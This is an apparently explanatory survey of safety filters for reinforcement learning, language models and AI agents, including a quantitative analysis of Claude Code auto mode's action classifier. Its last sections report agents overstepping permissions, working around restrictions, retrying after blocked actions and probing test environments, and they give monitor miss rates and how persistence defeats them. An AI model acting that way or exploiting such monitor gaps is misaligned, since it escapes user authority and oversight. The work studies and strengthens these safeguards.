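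Any policy behind this filter stays safe if the run starts in $\Omega^*$. Suppose the run is in $\Omega^*$ at step $t$. At least one safe action exists there, by the definition of a controlled-invariant set, and the filter executes a safe action, so every possible state at step $t+1$ is also in $\Omega^*$. By induction, the run never leaves $\Omega^*$, which contains no failures.

The proof does not depend on the policy, which could be untrained, trained for another task or chosen by an adversary. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards, so one filter can work for many policies. A filter that uses a smaller controlled-invariant set gives the same guarantee but overrides more actions.

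### What the guarantee says about performance

Theorem 1 of Oh and colleagues concerns training a policy with a perfect filter in place. It assumes that runs start in $\Omega^*$, that transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The theorem has three parts:

- Every filtered run stays in $\Omega^*$, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces along the way.
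- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the MDP formed by the environment and the filter.
- If a policy's return in that MDP is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then the policy and filter together perform within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that is certain never to fail.

The third part holds because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones. Its possible outputs are therefore exactly the safe actions, so finding the best proposals is the same problem as finding the best safe policy.

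For a policy trained without the filter, the theorem guarantees safety but not performance. Suppose a robot learned to deliver parcels by crossing a busy road, and there is a safe footbridge 200 metres away. With the filter on, the robot keeps proposing "go" at the kerb and the filter keeps replacing it with "wait" until the battery runs out. A robot trained through the filter would learn to use the footbridge.

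Even for a policy trained through the filter, the theorem compares its return only with policies that are certain never to fail. If the brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the best such policy is to stand still, so a robot that never moves satisfies the theorem.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In one, a small car drives to a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it circles quickly inside a square wall. They compared two filters with ordinary training and with a method that limits expected cost, using five random seeds for each.

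The first filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allows the action if the car comes to a stop without a collision. It had no violations in either task. The second filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether a state is safe. It had some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. Oh and colleagues chose its threshold by trying several values and comparing returns and violations, so its violation count is probably somewhat too low. Both filters matched or exceeded the returns of the other methods.

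All the filtered policies in these experiments were trained with their filter on. The results therefore support the whole theorem, but they do not measure how well a policy performs when it gets a filter only after training.

### Limits on the risk of a whole run

The perfect filter would never let the delivery robot cross the road, because every crossing carries some risk. If the designer accepts a small risk, the filter has to calculate probabilities. The starting point is the lowest possible probability of failing from each state, which satisfies

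$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p_S(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s'), \qquad \beta = 1 \text{ in failure states.}$$

In the middle of the road, going at once (6%) is safer than waiting first (9.76%), so $\beta$ is 6% there. At the kerb, $\beta$ is zero because the robot can stay there. Entering the road and then acting as safely as possible has the same 7.88% risk as the uncorrected crossing. A filter with a 5% limit on the whole crossing therefore never lets the robot enter the road, while one with a 10% limit lets it cross.

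The filter also has to keep the robot within the limit after it has set out. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a risk allowance $q$ to the state. An action is acceptable if the next states can receive allowances $q'(s')$ such that

$$\sum_{s'} p_S(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

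Failure states have an allowance of 1. The first condition keeps the average allowance from growing, and the second ensures that the robot can always meet its allowance from the next state.

With a 10% limit, the robot has an allowance of $(0.10 - 0.02)/0.98 = 8.2\%$ once it has safely entered the road. "Go" fits within this allowance, but waiting first does not, so the filter makes the robot go even if the policy proposes to wait. With a 12% limit, the allowance at that point is 10.2%, which permits one wait. The allowance then falls to 6.5%, so the robot has to go. Tightening the limit can no longer trap the robot in the road, as it did when the corrector checked one step at a time.

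This works because the probability of failing within $n$ steps never exceeds the current allowance $q$, which we prove by induction on $n$. For $n = 0$, the probability is 1 in failure states, where the allowance is also 1, and 0 in all other states. If the bound holds for $n-1$ steps, then the probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most the average of the next allowances, and the first condition keeps that average at or below $q$.

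Stopping the calculation of $\beta$ too early can make a dangerous action look safe. The calculation usually starts with zero in every non-failure state and applies the formula repeatedly, so its estimates approach the true values from below. After one round, the value in the middle of the road is 4%, the immediate risk of waiting. Entering the road then seems to carry a 5.9% risk instead of 7.88%, so a filter with a 6% limit would wrongly allow it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that also produce an upper bound. Their method met limits between 0.1% and 5% in all six test environments, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states.

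In their method, the agent learns to choose allowances along with its actions. An existing policy does not output allowances, so a corrector has to set them by a rule. This is easy in the road crossing, where each action has only one outcome other than a collision. When an action has several outcomes, dividing the allowance poorly among them can cause unnecessary overrides, but the limit still holds.

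*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a simpler rule that can fail. It blocks an action if its probability of failure exceeds that of the safest action by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 8 percentage points, this filter lets the robot enter the road, which is 7.88 points riskier than staying. It then lets the robot wait at every step, because each wait is only 3.76 points riskier than going. The filter doesn't count past risk, so if the robot keeps waiting, the total probability of failure again approaches 100%.

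*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides a run's risk limit into smaller limits for its steps. The filter allows an action if taking it and then following a backup policy carries less risk than the step's share. If the backup policy is completely safe from the starting state, the filter keeps the run within its limit for any policy. But an equal division is as inflexible as any fixed limit on single actions. If a 10% limit is spread over 100 steps, each step is allowed only 0.1%, and the robot never leaves the kerb.

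Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a remaining allowance instead and subtracting only the immediate risk of each action. If the filter subtracted the full 7.88% when the robot entered the road, it would count the risk of the second move twice, because the 7.88% already includes that risk. Only about 2% would remain, which is too little for the second move.

### Budgets for total cost

A risk allowance is a kind of budget. Like the counts in the doughnut example, any budget has to become part of the state, because whether an action is acceptable depends on how much of the budget the run has already used. If the delivery robot is allowed an hour of detours per trip, a 20-minute detour is acceptable after 10 minutes of detours but not after 50.

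*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds the remaining budget $K_t$ to the state and updates it by

$$K_{t+1} = K_t - D_{t+1},$$

where $D_{t+1}$ is the damage at that step. Running out of budget then becomes a forbidden state, and the elimination procedure applies as before. If $m(s)$ is the smallest budget sure to be enough for the rest of the trip from $s$, then $(s,K)$ is in the largest safe set exactly when $K \ge m(s)$.

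The filter needs to forecast how much time the robot will still need, as well as track how much it has used. Suppose the robot has 30 minutes left and a closed bridge will make the trip home take 15. A filter that only tracks time used would allow a 20-minute detour, because 10 minutes would remain. A filter that looks ahead would block the detour, because those 10 minutes would not be enough to get home. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which computes a safe set for each remaining budget and removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

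The larger state requires more computation. With 1,000 locations and a budget of 0 to 60 whole minutes, the table has 61,000 entries. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same approach for budgets that a run may not exceed at any step, adding the amount used so far to the state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a filter that needs less computation. It limits how much of the budget the next action may use, based on the budget and number of steps remaining. This limit protects the budget only if it also accounts for what later steps will use, as with the closed bridge.

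Many training methods limit only the expected total cost, which still permits rare disasters. If the limit is an average of £10 of damage per trip, a robot can cause £10,000 of damage on one trip in a thousand and none on the others. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a guarantee that holds "with high probability" may only mean that the average is probably below the limit. Such a guarantee does not limit the cost of a particular run.

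A limit on expected cost restricts how often disasters happen. If costs can't be negative, an average of £10 per trip means that at most one trip in a thousand can cost £10,000 or more. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, which is what the road-crossing filter limits. Only a limit of zero rules out collisions altogether, and Oh and colleagues describe their own problem as this limiting case.

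### Four ways to build a filter

The usual kinds of filter all need a model of how the system behaves, and their guarantees are weaker when that model is learned from data.

| Filter | What it needs | With a correct model | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state shield | A list of states and possible transitions, with probabilities if some risk is acceptable | Certain safety, or a limit on the risk | Safety with high probability after enough trials |
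| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid barrier | Certain safety | Safety only if a margin covers the model's errors |
| Predictive filter | A model that covers every possible movement, and a fallback that ends somewhere safe | Certain safety | Safety only if the predictions cover what happens |
| Learned safety critic | A simulator or recorded experience that includes failures | Certain safety only if the critic is also exact | No formal guarantee, only a measured safety rate |

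The calculation for the robot on the pavement is a small finite-state shield. For systems with continuous states, designers first divide the states into cells, as Brorholt and colleagues did for the filters in their bouncing-ball and cruise-control experiments. They simulated each system from sample points in every cell to find which cells could come next, then ran the elimination on the cells. The samples can miss a possible transition, so the result does not prove safety.

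Rare transitions cause the same problem when a shield is built from real data. If an action leads to failure once in 10,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials will include no failure. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate that keeping the error in a 20-step forecast to 1% requires a learned model whose transition probabilities are within about 0.05 percentage points of the true ones. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of trials needed for each action in each state, including the dangerous actions. *ProSh* (2025) also describes a risk allowance that works without a known model, but the conditions on the allowance then hold only approximately.

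In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) start with no model. Their shield is a table of actions that have proved catastrophic, and it prevents the agent from repeating them. The agent has to make each mistake once, although a fleet of robots can share one table. It can also be hard to identify the action responsible. If the robot on the pavement reaches the road from $(0,2)$, blocking its last action would not help, since every action there fails. The mistake was increasing its speed to 3 at $(5,2)$, two steps earlier. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action was responsible, perhaps by experts who investigate the accident.

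A barrier function $h$ replaces the list of safe states with a formula that is at least zero in safe states. The filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

so the system may approach the edge of the safe set only gradually. For the robot on the pavement, a valid barrier is $h(d,v) = d - v(v-1)/2$, the pavement left after the robot brakes to a stop. Braking keeps $h$ unchanged, so an acceptable action always exists. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the perfect filter. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot at $(3,2)$ has $h = 2$ and must keep it at 1 or more. It therefore has to brake, although the perfect filter would let it continue to $(1,2)$.

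A barrier that ignores part of the dynamics can fail completely. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tested barriers on an object that moves along a line with limited acceleration. The barriers came from a simplified model in which velocity could change instantly. Among runs that could be kept safe from their starting state, a cautious setting kept 99.95% safe. A setting that allowed a faster approach to the boundary kept none of them safe, because the object could not brake in time.

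Predictive filters check one plan at a time instead of computing the whole safe set. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a filter that combines one step of the robot's intended movement with a complete emergency stop. The filter calculates all the space that the robot and nearby obstacles could occupy during that time. If these spaces do not overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency stop from the last plan that passed the check. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop.

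The guarantee requires bounds on disturbances, measurement errors and the movement of obstacles. It also requires a state in which the robot can safely remain. Thumm and colleagues use a complete stop, which suits a robot arm in a factory. Stopping in the middle of a road is dangerous, so the emergency plan there would have to end on a pavement.

A learned safety critic estimates how much harm an action will lead to if the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. Zhang and colleagues define harm $h(s)$ so that it is positive in unsafe states (the opposite sign from a barrier). In a deterministic system, the ideal critic satisfies

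$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An action is acceptable if $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$. With exact values, this identifies the same safe states as the elimination procedure. A neural network can approximate the critic for systems with far too many states to list, but the approximation may be wrong in exactly the states that matter.

### How learned filters perform

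Zhang and colleagues trained a critic, a filter and a policy together on simulated robots. In Lemma 1, they apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to show that training through a perfect filter finds the best safe policy. They add that the lemma guarantees nothing about the controller they deploy, because that controller's filter is only approximately perfect. The controller also discounts future harm and uses a finite penalty for unsafe actions, which introduces further error.

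The results were still good. A humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without entering protected areas, which represented space occupied by people. It succeeded in 80.4% of 4,096 runs without a filter and in 99.95%, or all but two, with the filter, which kept 97% of the unfiltered return. In a harder test that began each run with a push, the filter raised the success rate from 21.5% to 85.5%. When the learned filter finds no safe action, it looks for the least harmful one, and the robot sometimes fell over to avoid the protected area.

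Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy without exposing it to the filter's corrections. In the circle task from Safety Gym, this policy earned a return of 9.0 with the filter on, compared with 19.2 for the policy trained with the corrections, and 98.4% of its runs were safe, compared with 100%. A perfect filter would have kept both policies equally safe, but this filter also learned from the policy's experience. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional unsafe proposals made the filter harder to train.

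Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied four-legged robots that compete in a touchdown game. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers prove that if both players train to equilibrium with perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. With their learned filter, which is imperfect, the robots avoided violations in about 90% of games when both players had the same task.

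They also added the filter to finished policies. The table gives their results for a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| How the policy trained | Wins without filter | Wins with filter added | Safe without filter | Safe with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
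| Limit on expected cost | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Penalty that adjusts to a cost limit | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The policy that trained through the filter won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%. Adding the filter after training made three of the four finished policies safer, but three of the four won less often. A violation loses the game, so better safety should have brought more wins. The overrides must therefore have lost these policies more games than they saved. In the version where both robots had the same task, adding the filter raised safety for all four, by up to 22.4 percentage points, and changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. The results for finished policies varied considerably between training runs, and win rates also depend on the opponents in the tournament.

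### Improving an unchanged policy's performance

If retraining is not an option, a filter can still use its forecasts to choose better substitute actions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies this to a policy that chooses actions from a table of learned values. If the policy could propose an unsafe action within the next few steps, the filter makes a temporary copy of the values for nearby states, leaving the original table unchanged. It then simulates possible routes with the safety rules in force, updates the copy and picks the best action.

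The filter uses two models. The first, a safety model, includes every transition that could happen and comes with a fallback controller that the designer must supply. The filter uses this model to check every action before the robot takes it, so the robot never violates the constraints if it starts in a state the fallback controller covers. The second model, learned from experience, only helps the filter choose between safe actions, so mistakes in it can lengthen the route but can't cause a collision.

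Jin and colleagues tested predictive filters on a small grid where new obstacles blocked the route that the policy had learned. Without a filter, the robot hit an obstacle. With an ordinary filter that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it stayed in front of the obstacle indefinitely. The predictive filter with the shortest horizon sent the robot in a loop. When the filter looked one step further ahead, the robot reached the goal by a route that was on average 6% longer than the shortest route. Another step reduced this to 5% but raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move.

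Longer forecasts help less when obstacles move. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either test grid. To guarantee safety, a filter must avoid all 25 cells.

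## Do single-step corrections work for language models and AI agents?

A language model is a policy, and each text it writes is a run. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it draws one and adds it to the text. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Each new token becomes part of the state, so correcting one token changes every state that follows.

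An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run a command or open a web page. Each tool call is an action, and its result becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next action. A tool call can also have effects outside the text that later text doesn't undo, such as deleting a file.

### What masking does to a text

The simplest correction to a language model is masking, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model writes two-token texts. The first token is A or B with equal probability, and the second is a safe or unsafe ending. The ending is safe 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Neither A nor B is unsafe in itself, so masking unsafe tokens has no effect until the second step, where it removes the unsafe endings. Half of the finished texts still begin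 with A.

Now suppose we let the model write freely and keep only the texts that end safely. Safe texts that begin with A make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of all the output, and safe texts that begin with B make up 45%, so only 10% of the texts we keep begin with A.

Both methods produce only safe texts, but masking changes the model more. It makes safe texts that begin with A ten times as common and those that begin with B only slightly more common, while conditioning makes both twice as common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is 1.74 bits for masking and 1 bit for conditioning, which is the lowest possible here for any method that produces only safe texts.

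To get the first token right, a corrector has to know how likely a safe ending is after each option. Let $V(y_{1:t})$ be the probability that the original model ends safely if it continues from the first $t$ tokens. The corrected probability of the next token is

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \pi(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{V(y_{1:t})}{V(y_{1:t-1})}.$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.5 before the first token. The corrected probability of A is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 10%, as it should be.

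The formula works for texts of any length. When we multiply the corrected probabilities along a text, each $V$ between the first and the last appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The last $V$ is 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one. The corrected probability of a safe text is therefore its original probability divided by the model's overall chance of ending safely, which is exactly what conditioning gives.

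This $V$ is a value function. With a reward of 1 for a safe ending and 0 for everything else, it is the expected return from a state under the original policy, which equals $1 - h_\pi$, where $h_\pi$ is the probability of later harm. A corrector can therefore adjust one token at a time and still get the whole text right, provided that the weight on each token reflects what may come later.

### Masks that follow a grammar

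Programmers often use masks to make a model produce valid code or data. A grammar defines which texts are valid, and the mask removes any token that would make valid text impossible. The model can then always continue towards a valid text, much as a system in a controlled-invariant set can always stay in it. But the mask doesn't distinguish between a token with one unlikely valid continuation and a token with thousands of likely ones.

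*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. A model generates five tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that begins with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely under the original model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, 00000 has a probability of 1/2, because the mask forces every token after an initial 0. Each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

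Park and colleagues call $V$ "expected future grammaticality". *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes how their method, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it samples, subtracting the probability of each invalid beginning it finds. In the example, a single pass through 00000 is enough to correct the estimate of $V$ after an initial 0. The pass reveals four invalid branches with a combined probability of 15/16 after that 0, so the estimate falls from 1 to 1/16. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is then 1/17.

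Real texts can go wrong in many more ways. ASAp is efficient when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to discover each error separately, and that the number of errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Rejection sampling avoids estimating $V$ by generating complete texts and discarding the invalid ones. This takes two attempts on average in the example with A and B, but a thousand if only one text in a thousand is valid.

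*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two more methods that converge to the right distribution. One develops many partial texts in parallel and periodically resamples them, which suits graphics processors but needs more memory. The other starts with a complete text and repeatedly revises it from some point onwards. A corrector can therefore avoid the distortion without changing the model's weights, but it has to generate or store more text.

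If retraining is possible, the model can learn to adapt to its mask, as a robot can learn to adapt to its filter. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to do this and compares the result with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token the mask permits. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, with no extra computation when the model is used. On two of the tasks, the trained models matched or beat sampling methods that generated ten times as much text. Some of the gain may come from additional training on the task itself, so the 9.8 points can't be attributed solely to undoing the harm from masking.

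### A safety budget for each answer

Nobody can write a grammar for harmless text. Ji and colleagues instead use a learned cost model that scores the harm in a partial answer, and they limit the total cost of the answer to a budget $d$. As with a robot's budget for detours, the amount remaining becomes part of the state. If step $t$ costs $C_t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the remaining budget follows

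$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Later costs are discounted, so dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma$ expresses it in terms of the next step. The corrector's objective is to give the most helpful answer, with a huge penalty in any state where the budget has run out.

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem keeps every answer within the budget with probability 1 if its expected cost is finite even when the penalty is infinite. This condition fails when no policy can stay within the budget with probability 1. The proof also requires that costs are never negative, so that later tokens cannot offset the costs of earlier ones.

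The InferenceGuard program approximates the optimal policy by search. It samples several continuations of the answer, each a block of tokens long, and keeps the most promising. If the cost model can score only complete answers, a small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. This network learns from the language model's own answers, and the language model's weights don't change.

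InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had such training. The failures on Alpaca show how far a limited search with learned predictions can fall short of the theorem's guarantee. The perfect score on Beaver doesn't establish that every answer was harmless, because the same cost model defines the constraint in both the search and the test. If it wrongly scores a harmful answer as harmless, the answer counts as safe.

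Ji and colleagues added the remaining budget to two methods that choose one token at a time, but this did not work. The budget had no effect on either method until it ran out, and by then neither could change its earlier tokens. Like the filter that ignored the closed bridge, a check on each token can allow an opening that leaves too little of the budget for any sensible ending. A corrector that compares longer continuations can detect this while it can still choose another opening.

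Ji and colleagues also compared InferenceGuard with methods that add a fixed penalty for harm to each answer's score. These methods kept average harm reasonable but still let some answers exceed the harm limit, and they made already safe answers less helpful.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

A guardrail is a program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs, and most refuse when they detect a problem. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing is not enough for agents, because the harm comes from the consequences of their actions. Refusing can also be dangerous, as when an agent causes a crash by declining to steer a fast car away from an obstacle.

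Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a filter that reads and writes text. Like the learned safety critics described earlier, it estimates how close an action will bring the system to failure if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If it predicts a failure, it replaces the action with one from a recovery policy. They trained the critic and the recovery policy together by fine-tuning a small, one-billion-parameter language model in a simulator.

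In one task, a language model steers a car past obstacles, using only a written description of the road. Pandya and colleagues first let several trained controllers drive the whole way.

| Controller | What it learned from | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Simulated consequences, with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step, ideal labels | The full-information controller's verdict on each action | 81.9% | 16.2% |
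| ReGuard | Simulated consequences, from text alone | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step, realistic labels | Another language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |

The one-step controller with ideal labels did nearly as well as the best controller, so judging actions one at a time loses little performance when each judgment accounts for later consequences, as the weights do in the two-token example. The realistic one-step controller did badly because its labels came from a language model that was poor at predicting consequences.

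The timing of an intervention matters as much as the choice of substitute action. Pandya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the next move would cause a crash and used it to guard other language models. Stopping the run when the classifier raised an alarm did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Letting the one-step controller with ideal labels take over instead brought no substantial improvement, because by then a crash was often unavoidable. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with each of the three models it guarded, although Pandya and colleagues had trained it with only the smallest.

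ReGuard still recognized only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail, because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover.

A shopping task shows how harm can arise without any single bad action. An agent must bring the total in a shopping cart below $50 before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. Removing any item brings the total closer to the limit, so a check on single actions would allow the agent to remove a cheap one. But that leaves one fewer removal for the expensive items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also managed seven without special training, so a separate filter may add little when a capable model already plans well, but eight carts are too few to conclude much more.

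Training a guardrail this way requires a simulator that reliably reports harm. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining one is still an open problem for many kinds of agent.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A simulator of everything a coding agent could do to a company's computers would be very hard to build. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks single actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions such as reading a file skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because the user can review them later. All other actions go through a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and a slower check with explicit reasoning then reviews whatever the first one flags.

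The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including earlier ones. Because it uses this history, it is not strictly a per-decision correction, but its task is to judge the proposed action rather than forecast the rest of the plan. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a dangerous action.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

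| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces false alarms but misses more overeager actions, a tradeoff similar to moving a threshold. The false-alarm rate has to be low because errors accumulate over a session. If errors are independent, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 tool calls contain at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.4% per call, and practically all do at 8.5%. With the second check, the classifier misses about nine of the 52 overeager actions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

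*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which human approval was much less reliable than auto mode's classifier. Each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large.

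Real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users may explain some of this gap.

More information about the current state also helps the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

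The results depend heavily on which actions are tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permissions and blocked 22 of the 111 that did not. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the types of action it is meant to review. The test used constructed prompts that varied the risk and reach of an action, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary sessions. A second-hand summary deserves less weight than Anthropic's detailed figures, but the difference is a reason not to assume a 17% miss rate for a new kind of task.

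### Does blocking one action end a plan?

When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. The denial becomes part of the state from which the policy proposes its next action. Unlike the delivery robot that kept proposing "go", a language model can try another way to reach the same goal, which may be worse. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public site, but the classifier blocked it.

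Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The cases show that an agent can carry on with a plan after one way of pursuing it is closed. They do not show how often an agent persists after a denial, because the restrictions were different from auto mode's denials.

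How common this is remains unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Incidents from evaluations may also overstate how often agents persist in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and found that all six did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the results substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was not.

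Persistence makes a classifier's miss rate more serious. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions independently, and after each denial the agent tries another dangerous action with probability $r$. The chance that one gets through before the third denial is

$$0.17\left(1 + 0.83r + (0.83r)^2\right).$$

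This is 17% if the agent always gives up after a denial, 27% if it retries half the time, and 43% if it always retries. Without a limit on denials, an agent that always retried would eventually succeed.

Ending the task at the first denial would keep the figure at 17%, but false alarms would also end tasks, which in the earlier example would stop 55% of harmless sessions. Anthropic accepts this drawback in a narrower setting. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human when it detects a model trying to probe or escape a testing environment. A false alarm there ends one test run, while a missed attempt could affect systems outside the test.

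A developer can also remove the dangerous options from the environment. Rijo reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This protects outside websites without requiring the developer to recognize each dangerous action, but it rules out evaluations that need the live web.

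### What favours single-step checks

Checking single actions is most useful when the action itself does the harm, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The classifier can then recognize the danger from the command and the record so far, and blocking the command prevents that harm regardless of the agent's plan. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that auto mode had allowed.

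Such checks also take little compute. Auto mode's first check produces a single token, and most of the actions it reviews need no further check. An auditor can run a log of old tool calls through the classifier and count its errors, as Anthropic did with 10,000 calls. Auditing a forecast like ReGuard's also requires finding out what would have happened after each action, which usually takes a simulator.

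Single-step checks are weaker when the harm depends on a total or on the order of actions. Keeping a simple record is an easy way to catch some of these cases. For example, a running total of purchases stops an agent from overspending in many small steps, though it would not have stopped the agent that removed the wrong items from its cart. Because a classifier does not eliminate risk, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.
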